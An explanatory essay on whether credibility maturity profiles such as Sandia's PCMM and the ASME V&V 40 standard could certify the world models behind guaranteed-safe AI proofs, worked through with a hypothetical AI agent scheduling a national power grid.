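# Whether a credibility maturity profile could certify world models in guaranteed-safe AI

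## What are guaranteed-safe AI and credibility maturity profiles?

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of a given disaster stays below a stated limit. The proof is about a mathematical model of the system's surroundings, so the guarantee can be no better than that model. Engineers who simulate aircraft, reactors and weapons have long had to decide how far to trust a model. Some record their assessment in a credibility maturity profile, which separately rates the evidence behind each element of a modelling effort.

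### The parts of a guarantee

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named and defined guaranteed-safe AI as a family of approaches to AI safety. They argue that testers who try to provoke bad behaviour can find failures but cannot show that none remain. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users got round its precautions within a day of its release. Similarly, a million miles of driving without human intervention is evidence of a car's failure rate only if the roads in service resemble the roads in the trial. For AI systems that could do catastrophic harm, Dalrymple and colleagues want developers to meet quantitative standards at least as strict as those for aircraft and nuclear plants, and to support their safety claims with an argument that outsiders can check.

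Their Definition 3.1 bases the guarantee on a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable, often as a limit on the probability of harm. It should encode society's tolerance for risk, which they think people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect the world. Without one, a proof can cover only the relation between the system's inputs and outputs, for instance that a chatbot never prints a certain string. Harm comes from the effects of those outputs, so a specification about harm has to relate inputs to outcomes. The world model supplies the step from output to outcome.

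The verifier checks whether the AI system meets the specification relative to the world model. At best, it produces a formal proof that the system always complies. If that isn't feasible, it may produce an upper bound on the probability of failure, or an estimate that converges to such a bound as computing time grows.

Under the definition, the world model should also cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that bear on the specification and, where feasible, should conservatively overapproximate them. An overapproximate model allows more behaviour than the world does. For example, a modeller who cannot predict when people will plug in their cars can include every possible time in the model, and a plan that is safe for all of them is safe for the true one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour in general this way, with a set of possible behaviours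 for each person and a verifier that has to check the specification against every one. But if the model allows too much, there may be no useful plan that passes.

An appendix to the paper states the definition formally. A policy $\pi$ is the AI system's rule for choosing actions. For each state of the world $s$ and each action $a$, the world model $m(s,a)$ gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next. A single distribution represents ordinary chance, while several also represent Knightian uncertainty, which can't be assigned probabilities. The specification is a function $\psi(\pi, m)$ with values between 0 and 1, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system qualifies if the result falls in a permissible range, for example at or below 0.0001.

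These formulas use the model $m$ in the specification and the verifier, but no step compares it with measurements of the actual world. The verbal definition requires the model to cover all relevant effects, but the symbolic definition does not. It could hardly do so, because whether a model covers everything that can happen is an empirical question that no proof starting from the model can settle. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that people must be able to trust the world model. They want it to be interpretable, to include its own uncertainty and the limits of its applicability, and to be open to monitoring while the system runs.

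How much trust that takes depends heavily on the task. One of their examples is an AI system that translates software from one programming language into another. Its world model consists of constraints on the program's inputs and assumptions about what an attacker can do. Another is an agent that proposes geoengineering schemes, whose world model is a model of the climate.

The main funded attempt to build such systems is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In May 2026 the programme's director, Ammann, judged in *Safeguarded AI* that governments had become less likely to agree in time to deploy powerful AI only through verifiable gatekeepers. The programme's first area of application is now cybersecurity, and balancing an energy grid is still among the later ones. Ammann also expects that, as AI takes over the search for proofs,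 people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. Those assumptions include the world model, which is a large assumption for a power grid.

### A grid agent as an example

Suppose an AI agent schedules a national electricity grid. Every half hour, or 17,520 times a year, it decides how much each generator produces, when batteries charge and discharge, and when parked electric cars draw power. Before a plan takes effect, the verifier checks it against a world model of the power stations, lines, weather, electricity demand and car owners' habits. The specification allows at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the agent's actions cause a national blackout. A blackout that a storm would have caused regardless of the agent's actions does not count.

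The limit follows a comparison with nuclear power in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025). Nuclear standards often require the chance of a dangerous failure to stay under 1 in 10,000 a year. Dalrymple wrote after the April 2025 outage in Spain and Portugal, which lasted about ten hours and which he links to at least eight deaths and billions of euros in damage. In his proposal, which has the same structure as the example, experts turn requirements such as a minimum voltage into equations, the AI system has to prove that its actions satisfy them, and a separate program checks the proof. He writes that the assurance holds as long as the real setting is consistent with the mathematical model, and that operators should continuously monitor whether it still is.

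The agent is hypothetical, but researchers are working on its parts. SAGEflex, an Oxford project led by Morstyn under the ARIA programme, set out to let AI agents coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid. System operators have not adopted the technique it uses because it lacks safety guarantees, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI*. In related work, Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn (2026), in *GradMAP*, trained a separate neural network for each device against a model of the physics of power flow in a local network. The example's single agent is a simplification, since the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* describes central dispatch of millions of devices as infeasible because of the computing and communication required.

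Spread evenly over the year, the limit leaves each of the 17,520 decisions a risk of about 1 in 175 million. A footnote in the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues makes it possible to work out what this requires of the world model. Let the model be wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and let a proof establish that the agent is safe relative to the model for $n$ steps. Then the agent is safe in the real world with probability at least

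$$(1-\epsilon)^n.$$

If a model is wrong once in a million half hours, the formula gives about 98.3% for $n = 17{,}520$, which allows a blackout risk of up to 1.7% a year, more than 170 times the limit. To meet the limit, $\epsilon$ could be no larger than about 1 in 175 million, even if the proof ruled out all risk inside the model. The formula is pessimistic because it treats every model error as a blackout, and most errors on a real grid would do no harm. But it still needs a figure for $\epsilon$, which the verifier cannot supply.

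### How engineers check a simulation

Engineering fields that rely on simulation have their own terms for this problem. In a tutorial, Hemez (2009) gives the usual definitions. Verification checks that a program faithfully implements the underlying mathematics and solves it correctly. Validation determines how accurately the simulation represents the real system.

Verification in this sense has two parts. Code verification asks whether the program implements its numerical methods correctly. Testers run it on problems with known exact answers and check whether the error shrinks at the expected rate as the calculation becomes finer. Solution verification asks how much numerical error remains in one particular result, and whether anyone made a mistake in preparing the inputs or reading the outputs. Romero calls code verification "code-centric" and solution verification "application-centric"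 in *On Model Validation and Extrapolation for Best-Estimate-Plus-Uncertainty Predictions*. For the grid, code verification might mean running the power-flow program on a network small enough to solve by hand. Solution verification might mean simulating the failure of a large generator, halving the time step, and checking how much the predicted dip in the grid's frequency changes.

Validation requires measurements from the grid itself. Operators could compare the simulated dip with the one their instruments recorded the last time a large generator failed. In *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation* (2007), Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano of Sandia National Laboratories use "validation" only for this kind of comparison between a model's results and measurements. They treat predicting what happens in untested conditions and deciding whether the model is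 accurate enough for its purpose as two separate tasks. They found that a broader meaning causes confusion between the people who present validation results and the people who use them. So when an engineer reports, in this narrow sense, that a team has validated a grid model, it means the team has measured the model's errors, which may still be too large.

"Verification" thus means different things in the two fields. In guaranteed-safe AI, the verifier proves that, given the model, the agent's plans keep the risk of a blackout under the limit. Code and solution verification establish that a computer has solved the model's equations correctly. Either can succeed when the other fails. A program may solve the grid equations to eight digits and show that the agent's plan will end in a blackout. Or the verifier may produce a valid proof about a simulation whose time steps are too coarse to capture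 a half-second dip in frequency. Both can also succeed on a model whose equations are wrong about the grid, because only validation involves measurements of the grid.

Validation in turn covers only the conditions in which someone has compared the model with measurements, called the validation domain. NAFEMS, an association for engineering simulation, describes this domain as the region spanned by all the validation points. The application domain is the range of conditions in which people will rely on the model. In weather forecasting the two domains are nearly the same. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) compares forecasts by the US National Weather Service with the crude rule that the weather will stay as it is. Ninety per cent of actual temperatures fell within 6°F of the service's forecasts, and within 14°F of the crude ones. The comparison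 is simple because there are so many forecasts and thermometer readings.

There is also plenty of data for a grid model on ordinary half hours, but not on the conditions that bring a grid down. Dalrymple gives the example of a transformer that overheats in an unexpected heatwave just as cloud cover cuts renewable output. He rightly argues from this that testers can never try an AI controller in every situation. But the same coincidence may well lie outside the grid model's validation domain, in which case the proof has moved the gap in testing from the agent to the model without closing it. According to NAFEMS's *Predictions Outside the Validation Domain*, model-form uncertainty, the error that appears when a model's simplifying assumptions stop holding, quickly becomes the dominant unknown outside that domain.

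### What a high rating might mean

Some engineers grade the evidence for a model's credibility element by element instead of giving the model a single mark. Oberkampf and colleagues, for example, proposed the Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM), which rates six elements from 0 to 3, including code verification, solution verification and validation. A team might earn a 3 for code verification and a 1 for validation. The profile reports both scores, so readers can see that the code is well checked but that there are few measurements to validate the model.

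The regulator of the imaginary grid could receive a proof that the agent keeps the risk of a blackout under 1 in 10,000 a year, relative to the world model, along with a maturity profile that gives the model top ratings throughout. The regulator might decide that the profile justifies treating 1 in 10,000 as a statement about the real grid, and let the agent run. Oberkampf and colleagues offer some support for doing so. They describe the top level as commonly appropriate when a system's safety is certified mainly through simulation rather than tests of the complete system.

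Or the regulator might take the profile as a record of diligence, showing that the modellers did thorough work and that independent reviewers looked at it, but not how often the model will be wrong. This reading has more direct support. Oberkampf and colleagues state that the PCMM does not assess whether the predictions are accurate enough or whether the engineered system meets its requirements. Swiler and Knupp, also at Sandia, call the scheme a communication tool in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model (PCMM)* and say it must include a discussion of the supporting evidence.

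For the grid, the choice between the two depends on what top ratings imply about $\epsilon$. If they imply that the model errs less than once in 175 million half hours, or meets a looser limit that allows for harmless errors, the guarantee also holds for the real grid. If they imply nothing about $\epsilon$, the regulator needs another reason to let the agent run.

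## What does a maturity rating measure, and what does it leave out?

To earn top ratings under the PCMM, a team has to check its model thoroughly and have outsiders review the checks. For the most part, it doesn't have to find that the model's errors are small, so top ratings may imply little about $\epsilon$, the chance that the world model is wrong at a given step.

Oberkampf and colleagues devised the scheme after trying several others, including Capability Maturity Model Integration, which grades how organisations develop software, and Technology Readiness Levels, which NASA and the US Department of Defense use to grade new technology. Oberkampf's group found the grades hard to interpret because users had no clear account of what a grade meant or what to do with it.

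Oberkampf and colleagues were also answering two arguments they had heard for trusting a simulation. Some modellers claimed to predict better than their rivals because their simulation contained more detailed physics. Others would vouch for anything that a particular scientist produced. Oberkampf's group flatly rejects the first argument, and thinks no individual, however good, is enough for a large analysis. Experience with reactors and nuclear waste storage had convinced them that such an analysis survives harsh scrutiny only if people also assess the software, the numerical error, the validation and the uncertainty, so they rate these separately.

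### The six elements and the four levels

The levels have roughly the same meaning for every element. At level 0, a team has done little or no assessment and relies on individual judgement. At level 1, it has made some informal assessment, with some internal review. Level 2 calls for some formal assessment, and level 3 for formal assessment throughout, with independent groups reviewing essentially all of it. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it. Many teams meet only some of a level's requirements, and assessors can then give a fractional score, such as 1.5 for a team halfway between levels 1 and 2.

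Oberkampf and colleagues call for review by an external group at level 2 in their executive summary, but by an internal group in their main text.

The table gives the requirements at the two ends of the scale. Level 3 also demands independent peer review for every element.

| Element | Typical state at level 0 | What the team must do for level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and geometric fidelity | Little or no resemblance to the system's actual layout | Model every component as built, including gaps and fasteners, with essentially no simplification |
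| Physics and material model fidelity | Models of unknown form, or simple fits to data | Base all models on physics, with minimal calibration, two-way coupling between processes and a sound physical basis for any extrapolation |
| Code verification | Minimal testing of the software | Test how fast all important algorithms converge, and check all important features against rigorous benchmark solutions |
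| Solution verification | Numerical errors unknown or large | Show that numerical errors are small for all important outputs, and have independent analysts reproduce the important simulations |
| Model validation | Few comparisons with measurements, if any | Measure the accuracy of all important outputs in conditions directly relevant to the application, with well-characterised experimental uncertainty |
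| Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis | Single runs with fixed inputs | Treat natural variation and epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) comprehensively and separately, and study sensitivity to both parameters and models |

For validation, Oberkampf and colleagues distinguish separate effects tests, which isolate one process, from integral effects tests, which exercise many processes together. A test of how one power station responds to falling grid frequency would be a separate effects test, and a recording of the whole grid after a large generator fails would be an integral one. A team at level 3 needs an extensive database of both. The integral tests should closely resemble the application in hardware, conditions and coupled physics, and the team should make most of its predictions for them "blind", before it sees the results.

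The scheme also takes account of how a model was tuned. If two models match the measurements equally well, Oberkampf and colleagues credit one calibrated on isolated processes with more predictive capability than one calibrated on the behaviour of the whole system. A model tuned to whole-network recordings may match them because its errors happen to cancel, and the errors may stop cancelling in conditions that nobody has recorded.

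Each level also has a recommended use. Level 0 is commonly appropriate for early scoping studies and level 1 for preliminary design. Levels 2 and 3 both cover high-consequence systems, but they differ in how heavily the decision rests on simulation, and level 3 is for certification mainly by simulation. The grid agent falls under level 3 because nobody will risk a national blackout to test it.

Oberkampf and colleagues deliberately leave reproducibility, traceability and documentation out of the ratings because documents show only that evidence exists, while the ratings measure its quality. They still consider all three important, particularly for systems that could harm the public, and regulatory policy on reactors and nuclear waste requires them. The people who know an element best should rate it, so on some projects the project manager rates everything. A regulator who receives a row of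 3s would therefore still have to ask for the records behind them and find out who gave the scores.

### How verification caps the other ratings

When a simulated dip in the grid's frequency disagrees with the recorded one, the model's equations may be wrong, or the program may have solved the right equations badly. Even when the two agree, a numerical error can offset an error in the equations. A comparison with measurements therefore tests the equations only if the code is correct, the numerical error is small and the inputs were entered correctly. Oberkampf and colleagues report that these assumptions are commonly unfounded.

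They deal with this by limiting two of the ratings. If $C$ and $S$ are the scores for code and solution verification, then the scores for validation, $V$, and for uncertainty quantification, $U$, must satisfy

$$V \le \min(C,S)+2, \qquad U \le \min(C,S)+2.$$

If code verification is rated 1 and solution verification 0, the scores for validation and uncertainty quantification cannot exceed 2, even if assessors would have given validation a 3 on its own evidence. Assessors therefore have to rate the two verification elements first.

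The limit has an effect only when one of the verification scores is below 1, because the scale ends at 3. A team with a 1 for each can still earn a 3 for validation. At level 1 of solution verification, the analysts may have estimated the numerical error only qualitatively and checked only their own inputs. A grid model could thus have a top rating for validation although no one has shown that its time steps are fine enough to capture a half-second dip. A regulator who asks only about validation will not see the verification scores of 1 in the full profile.

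### Maturity, accuracy and adequacy

The ratings measure how complete and rigorous the work supporting a modelling effort is. They don't measure accuracy, which is how close the model's predictions come to measurements, or adequacy, which is whether the predictions are close enough for the decision at hand. Oberkampf and colleagues found that PCMM users commonly took a rise in the ratings to mean that the predictions had improved. The researchers expect accuracy to increase with the ratings in most cases, but they say the relationship is not exact.

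The example starts with a profile of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0], in the order of the table above. The final 0 means the team has not addressed uncertainty. The team then runs many simulations with varying inputs and finds that differences in weld strength have a large effect on the component. The last rating rises to 1, making the profile [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 1]. The predictions are as accurate as before, but the decision maker now has an estimate of how far weld strength could shift the result.

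The work that raises a rating can also reveal reasons to trust a system less. Suppose the grid team has always simulated the loss of a large generator with one fixed value for how quickly other power stations respond. It then tries a realistic range of values, and in some runs the frequency falls far enough to start a blackout. The team's rating for uncertainty goes up, but the regulator now has good reason to keep the agent switched off.

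The same holds for validation. Oberkampf and colleagues say that the validation element concerns how precisely and completely a team assessed the model's accuracy, and that a team does not need closer agreement with measurements to reach a higher level. A grid team whose model predicts frequency dips 40% smaller than the real ones qualifies for a 3 if it established this error in blind tests, with good instruments, across all the relevant conditions and under independent review.

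Solution verification is different, because a team reaches level 3 only if its numerical errors are small over the entire range of conditions in the application. Oberkampf and colleagues explain that this accuracy concerns how well the computed answer matches the model's own equations, and that it ensures a later comparison with measurements tests the physics. A 3 for this element gives the regulator some assurance about one contribution to $\epsilon$, although the level descriptions don't quantify "small". The profile does not limit the contribution from wrong equations.

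The ratings can be checked for adequacy in a later step, where the people who will use the model can set a required level for each element. The example in the 2007 report compares requirements of [2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 3] with an assessed profile of [1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0]. Physics fidelity and code verification meet their requirements and are marked green. Representation and validation are each one level short and are marked yellow. Solution verification is two levels short and is marked pink, and uncertainty quantification is three levels short and is marked red.

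These are still requirements on maturity, so the team could turn the whole table green without anyone comparing the model's error with the largest error the application can tolerate.

Oberkampf and colleagues expected some users to prefer a scale with adequacy built in, since it would seem to make decisions easier. They kept maturity and adequacy separate because they thought a combined scale would invite misuse. They also considered tying the levels to the decision maker's tolerance for risk, but rejected this because the risks of a complex system are costly to estimate, people differ in how much risk they accept, and the levels would again mix the state of the evidence with what someone requires of it.

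Their table does not fully keep the separation. The heading of its last column pairs level 3 with high-consequence decisions based on simulation, such as certification. A regulator could easily take this to mean that level 3 is enough to certify.

In practice, projects can also lower their requirements. Rider, Witkowski and Mousseau, in *UQ's Role in Modeling and Simulation Planning, Credibility and Assessment*, describe a Sandia project on predicting when metal structures fracture. The project set a target of level 2 for every element, but solution verification and validation both fell short. They write that in such cases everyone involved must either agree on a plan to close the gap or accept the gap and lower the requirement, and that limits on money, time or technique often prevent the team from closing it.

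In the same project, a warning disappeared without any new validation. Sandia teams also use a Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table, which lists the physical effects that matter to an application, how important each one is, and how well the model handles it. The team had assumed that a metal plate would not slip in its clamps during impact. It first ranked slipping high in importance and low in validation, which gave a red square. After several tests, the experimenters checked and concluded that the plate was not slipping. The team lowered the importance to "low", and the square turned green, although the validation ranking did not change. This was sensible, but the colour depended on the team's judgement of how much the gap mattered, which it could make only because it had thought of slipping.

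### Why the scores should not be combined

Oberkampf and colleagues strongly recommend against combining ratings into a single number, though a manager with dozens of them will want one. The levels are ordinal, so a 2 ranks above a 1, but the step from 1 to 2 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. The elements cannot be ranked against each other. They write that averaging the elements is like computing the strength of a chain by averaging the strength of its links.

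They also concede that the pressure to condense information for decision makers can be irresistible. In that case they propose reporting the lowest, average and highest scores, which they illustrate with a system of four subsystems.

| Element | Subsystem 1 | Subsystem 2 | Subsystem 3 | Subsystem 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Physics | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Code verification | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
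| Solution verification | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Validation | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Uncertainty quantification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The 24 scores range from 0 to 2 and add up to 25.5, an average of about 1.1, so the summary of minimum, average and maximum is [0.0, 1.1, 2.0]. The argument for including the minimum is that it draws the decision maker's attention to the worst score, and anyone who wants to know more can go back to the full table.

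The summary still leaves out a lot. The table contains three zeros, in three different elements and two subsystems, but the triple shows only that there is at least one. If the engineers on subsystem 2 raised both of their zeros to 0.5, the total would be 26.5 and the average would still round to 1.1, so the summary would stay the same even though two of the three worst scores in the system had improved.

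The ordinal scale is a more basic obstacle for the grid regulator than the loss of detail. Getting from a profile to $\epsilon$ requires a rule that turns ratings into probabilities. The PCMM has no such rule, and the order of the levels is not enough to derive one. Evidence from enough models with both known ratings and known error rates could supply one.

### The 2013 version and NASA's scale

Sandia's second generation of the scheme split the elements into sub-elements, and the third put more weight on the quality of the evidence. *Development of a Fourth Generation Predictive Capability Maturity Model* (Hills, Witkowski and colleagues, 2013) describes the next version, which has nine elements. This version adds an element for how well the team understands what its customer needs, and replaces the physics and validation elements with four on experimental data and on validation at different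 scales, from single materials to whole systems.

More strikingly, Hills and colleagues dropped the word "maturity" from the names of the levels and deleted the phrases that linked each level to a degree of consequence. They call this a large change in philosophy, made because people objected to being graded. They write that the goal had never really been to grade a simulation, although unclear writing had obscured this. They also reject the unwritten rule at Sandia that work for the nuclear weapons programme needs a rating of 2, because simulations with lower ratings often give decision makers very useful information, and the purpose of the PCMM is "to provide information, not make decisions". Rider and colleagues likewise came to see the scheme more as a tool for communication and planning than for assessment. The later version therefore lacks the link between level 3 and certification,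 which had given the regulator some reason to treat a top profile as a licence.

The 2013 version is stricter about extrapolation. In 2007, a team at level 3 could extrapolate beyond its tests if it relied on well-understood physical principles. In 2013, a team earns a 3 on the relevant sub-elements only if the application domain lies entirely inside the validation domain. A mixture of interpolation and extrapolation earns a 2, and pure extrapolation earns a 1. A grid model that has to cover unrecorded combinations of heatwave, cloud and equipment failure would therefore not get the top score.

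At level 3, the revised element for uncertainty requires the team to have identified and characterised all significant uncertainties "except for unknown/unknowns". No scheme could reasonably demand more, since nobody can list what they have failed to think of. But $\epsilon$ has to include the risk from those omissions, because a blackout counts whether or not the modellers imagined the failure that caused it.

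The scheme does not rate the skill and experience of the people who run the simulation. Hills and colleagues considered adding this, but put the idea aside for the time being as "too hot to handle." They also note that code and solution verification show whether a program carries out a numerical method correctly, but not necessarily whether the method suits the application. They expected that wider use in regulated fields, such as nuclear power or biomedical engineering, might require them to treat regulation more systematically.

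Like the PCMM, NASA's scheme separates a model's credibility from its adequacy for a purpose. Oberkampf and colleagues compared four earlier rating scales and found that only the one in the 2006 interim version of NASA's standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, explicitly excluded adequacy, which was judged after the assessment. They considered this a major step forward and adopted the principle. The interim scale had four points and emphasized believability and formality.

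Rider and colleagues trace NASA's Credibility Assessment Scale to the space shuttle accidents, particularly the loss of Columbia. When they wrote, NASA had adopted the approach but did not seem to be enforcing it. They contrast it with a method the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for analysing power plant accidents, which they count as an enforced standard. Still, they doubt that formal requirements are the most productive way to get rigour.

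### Do assessors agree, and do ratings track accuracy?

A regulator who relies on a rating needs some assurance that another assessor would have given the same one. Hills and colleagues report that the procedure at Sandia had ranged from a single analyst quickly filling in the table to teams reaching consensus over several meetings. They found some level descriptions so vague that even specialists in verification and validation could interpret them in several ways.

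They tried to fix this in 2013 by rewriting the descriptions, giving a pool of specialists nine hours of formal training, and sending those specialists to help four project teams assess their own simulations. The projects included the aerodynamics of a bomb carried by an aircraft and the safety of a complete system exposed to heat. In the heat project, several team members scored the same sub-elements, and the team reported that their scores varied relatively widely. It settled the differences ad hoc, which it attributed to group dynamics, the large number of sub-elements, or both. The aerodynamics team found the results too subjective to compare between projects, and the team working on a neutron tube called the scheme too complicated and too subjective.

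The evidence is thin, consisting of notes from four teams at one laboratory. They were using an intermediate version that Hills and colleagues then revised, and nobody calculated a measure of agreement. But the raters knew the simulations well and had just had help from trained specialists, so if anything the conditions favoured agreement. In the revised procedure, team members score the elements alone and then meet. If they can't agree, they record the range of scores, and the summary chart shows the lowest, middle and highest. A regulator would at least see the disagreement, but would still have to decide what to do about a validation rating somewhere between 1 and 3.

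The trials had clear benefits of another kind. The aerodynamics team found a gap in its validation plan and saw that it needed better documentation. Another team realised it needed to formalise how it checked input and output files. Teams talked more among themselves and with their customers. A tool for communication and planning should produce results like these, and a team that finds such gaps may then build a better model.

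To test directly whether higher ratings go with more accurate predictions, several teams would predict the outcome of an experiment before it took place, assessors would rate each team's work, and someone would check whether the higher-rated teams came closer to the measurements. Neither Oberkampf and colleagues nor Hills and colleagues report such a test, and none of the four trials compared ratings with prediction errors. Hills and colleagues quote questions from Pilch, who helped write the original scheme, including whether any generation of the tool helps analysts do better analysis and how to measure its benefit against its cost. In 2013, six years after Sandia introduced the PCMM, they described both questions as "yet to be answered".

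The expectation that accuracy commonly rises with the ratings therefore rests on the judgement of the people who designed the scheme. Their judgement is plausible, because teams that test their code find bugs, and teams that compare predictions with measurements find errors they can then correct. But the regulator would need to know how often a model errs, and a study showing that top-rated models err half as often as low-rated ones would not establish that, least of all for the rare conditions that lead to a blackout.

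## How much credibility is required when the model decides everything and failure is catastrophic?

A PCMM profile shows how thoroughly a team has checked its model, but not how thorough the team needed to be. Engineers who simulate medical devices can settle that beforehand with *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) standard known as V&V 40. Under this standard, a model needs more credibility the more a decision relies on it and the worse a wrong decision would be. For the grid agent, both are about as high as they can be. The method then gives the regulator a list of requirements. The grid team could meet most of the ones about software, but not the one about how closely its tests resemble the agent's real work.

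The 2018 edition is still the most recent. ASME (2026) has added a companion volume, VVUQ 40.1, which works through one example, finding which size of a knee-implant component is the worst case for fatigue tests.

### How V&V 40 sets a requirement

Users of V&V 40 begin with a question of interest, the specific question or decision that the model will help to address. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its advice to device makers on this standard in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In a webinar of the same title, FDA (2024) advised manufacturers to ask a narrow question about the real world, not about the model. Asking whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial loading is about the right scope, while asking whether it is safe is too broad.

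The grid regulator wants to know whether the agent keeps within its blackout limit on the real grid, but the verifier can check this only on the modelled grid.

The team then writes down the context of use, which is the model's role in answering the question, including whether any other evidence will count. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* describes two contexts of use with much the same modelling. In the first, engineers have modified a plate and rely on simulation alone to show that it still performs, having validated the model with bench tests of the old design. In the second, they are adding plates to the product line and run bench tests on the new plates as well, so the decision rests mainly on the experiments. Only in the first could a modelling error lead directly to a wrong decision.

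The team rates model risk based on the context of use. Model risk is the possibility that relying on the model leads to a wrong decision and so to harm. It combines model influence, which is how much the decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how bad a wrong decision would be. Pathmanathan, who presented the guidance for FDA, stressed that decision consequence doesn't depend on the model. Assessors consider only what would happen if the question were answered wrongly.

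Two invented examples in FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), a guidance on AI models in decisions about drugs, show how the ratings combine. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials everyone who took it was observed in hospital for 24 hours. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would be sent home. Nothing else informs the choice, so model influence is high. A mistake could leave someone without treatment during a severe reaction, so the consequence is also high. Together, these ratings make the model risk high.

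Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system uses images to check whether each contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from every batch by other means, which makes the model's influence low and the model risk medium.

The FDA based the first three of this guidance's seven steps on V&V 40. It issued the guidance as a non-binding draft in January 2025, and the US health department's guidance database still listed it as a draft in July 2026.

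### Credibility factors and applicability

Model risk determines how rigorous the evidence has to be. V&V 40 splits that evidence into 13 credibility factors, which *Recommendations for finite element modelling of nickel-titanium stents* groups under verification, validation and applicability. Each factor has a gradation of levels of rigour, usually three but sometimes two or four. For the number of test samples, the levels run from one sample, through several, to a large and statistically relevant number. The team picks a level for each factor as its credibility goal, and a medium model risk would justify a middle level.

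Two of the factors concern applicability. One is whether the team compared measurements with the outputs that the decision depends on. *Design and execution of a verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification plan*, a case study of blood flow in a heart with an implanted pump, calls these outputs quantities of interest. The other factor is how close the validation tests came to the context of use. The PCMM includes relevance in its validation rating, while V&V 40 rates it separately, so a reader can see when a team has excellent measurements that have little relevance to the decision.

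The published cases give an idea of how hard the higher goals are to reach. *Experimental and computational evaluation of knee implant wear and creep* simulated how an artificial knee wears and slowly deforms, and compared the results with physical tests. It rated the model on every credibility factor and compared each rating with the target for the model risk. It found the model credible for applications of low-to-medium model risk when both tests and simulations ran in displacement-controlled mode, in which the machine imposes set movements on the joint. Although a laboratory can repeat a wear test as often as its budget allows, the model did not qualify for the high-risk uses that would be comparable to the grid.

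V&V 40 implicitly assumes that a team can validate its model with well-controlled bench tests. FDA's 2023 guidance extends the method by recognising eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with animal, clinical and population data. It also recommends that manufacturers explain beforehand, preferably in a meeting with the agency, why the planned evidence would be enough, and judge afterwards whether the evidence they obtained is enough.

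The guidance covers models built on physical or biological first principles, but not purely statistical models or machine learning. The grid's world model would combine physical equations for power flow with patterns of demand and car owners' habits learned from data. When an engineer in the webinar asked how to assess such a combination, Pathmanathan advised separating the two parts as far as possible, applying the guidance to the physics, and using other FDA resources for the rest. He hoped for more specific guidance later. So even the field where this method is most developed had no settled way to assess the kind of model the agent would depend on.

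### The grid agent at the top of the scale

The world model's influence on the grid agent is total, because the verifier approves plans based on the model alone. FDA distinguishes a simulation that a manufacturer runs once to support an application from one built into a device. For the built-in kind, reviewers also have to judge how reliable the simulation will be in the field. The world model is the built-in kind, and the verifier would use it 17,520 times a year.

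The decision consequence is a national blackout. FDA recommends considering probability as well as severity when rating the consequence, but sponsors have to rate it irrespective of how they use the model. The grid team therefore can't cite the verifier's proof to lower the rating, because that would assume the model is right in order to decide how carefully to check it.

When both ratings are at the maximum, the default is the highest goal for every factor. The table shows what those goals might be for the grid. They are illustrative, since FDA lets manufacturers define their own gradations.

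| Credibility factors | Highest goal for the grid model | Could the team reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Code: numerical code verification, software quality assurance | Test every solver on problems with known answers, and test each software release | Yes |
| Calculation: discretisation error, solver error, use error | Show that finer time steps and tighter tolerances leave the important predictions unchanged, and have others check the inputs | Yes, given enough computing |
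| Model: form and inputs | Find out how far the results depend on the chosen equations and on each uncertain input | Partly, because no settled equations exist for people's behaviour |
| Comparator: test samples and conditions | Record many events in every relevant condition | For common events only |
| Assessment: matching of inputs, comparison of outputs | Give the model the same inputs as the real grid and compare every important output | Where operators have good instruments |
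| Applicability: relevance of outputs and of validation | Compare the outputs that decide whether a blackout occurs, in conditions that span the whole context of use | No |

The team can't establish applicability because the context of use includes the conditions in which grids collapse. Operators can't stage national blackouts to collect measurements, and the few real ones all happened without this agent in control. The team would therefore have to deploy the system to get the evidence it needs for permission to deploy it. A trial in one region would help, but a region can get support from its neighbours when something goes wrong, and a whole country may not be able to.

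On a looser reading, the method still leaves the grid team some options. A metal implant can heat up during an MRI scan and damage the patient's tissue. FDA gives this as a case in which validation with clinical data is very difficult, so modellers use a bench experiment. The grid team could similarly test its model on a laboratory network, or on an island with its own small grid, and argue that the results carry over. A team that misses a goal can also explain why its evidence is still sufficient. Craven, an FDA science adviser, said that deciding how much assessment to do often comes down to a justification, which can be subjective.

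The top goal for applicability is either impossible to meet or open to argument. The method helps the regulator most with factors where failures are easiest to find, such as solver errors. For applicability, the factor that matters most for blackouts, the regulator has to decide whether to accept the team's argument that an island's power grid resembles a country's.

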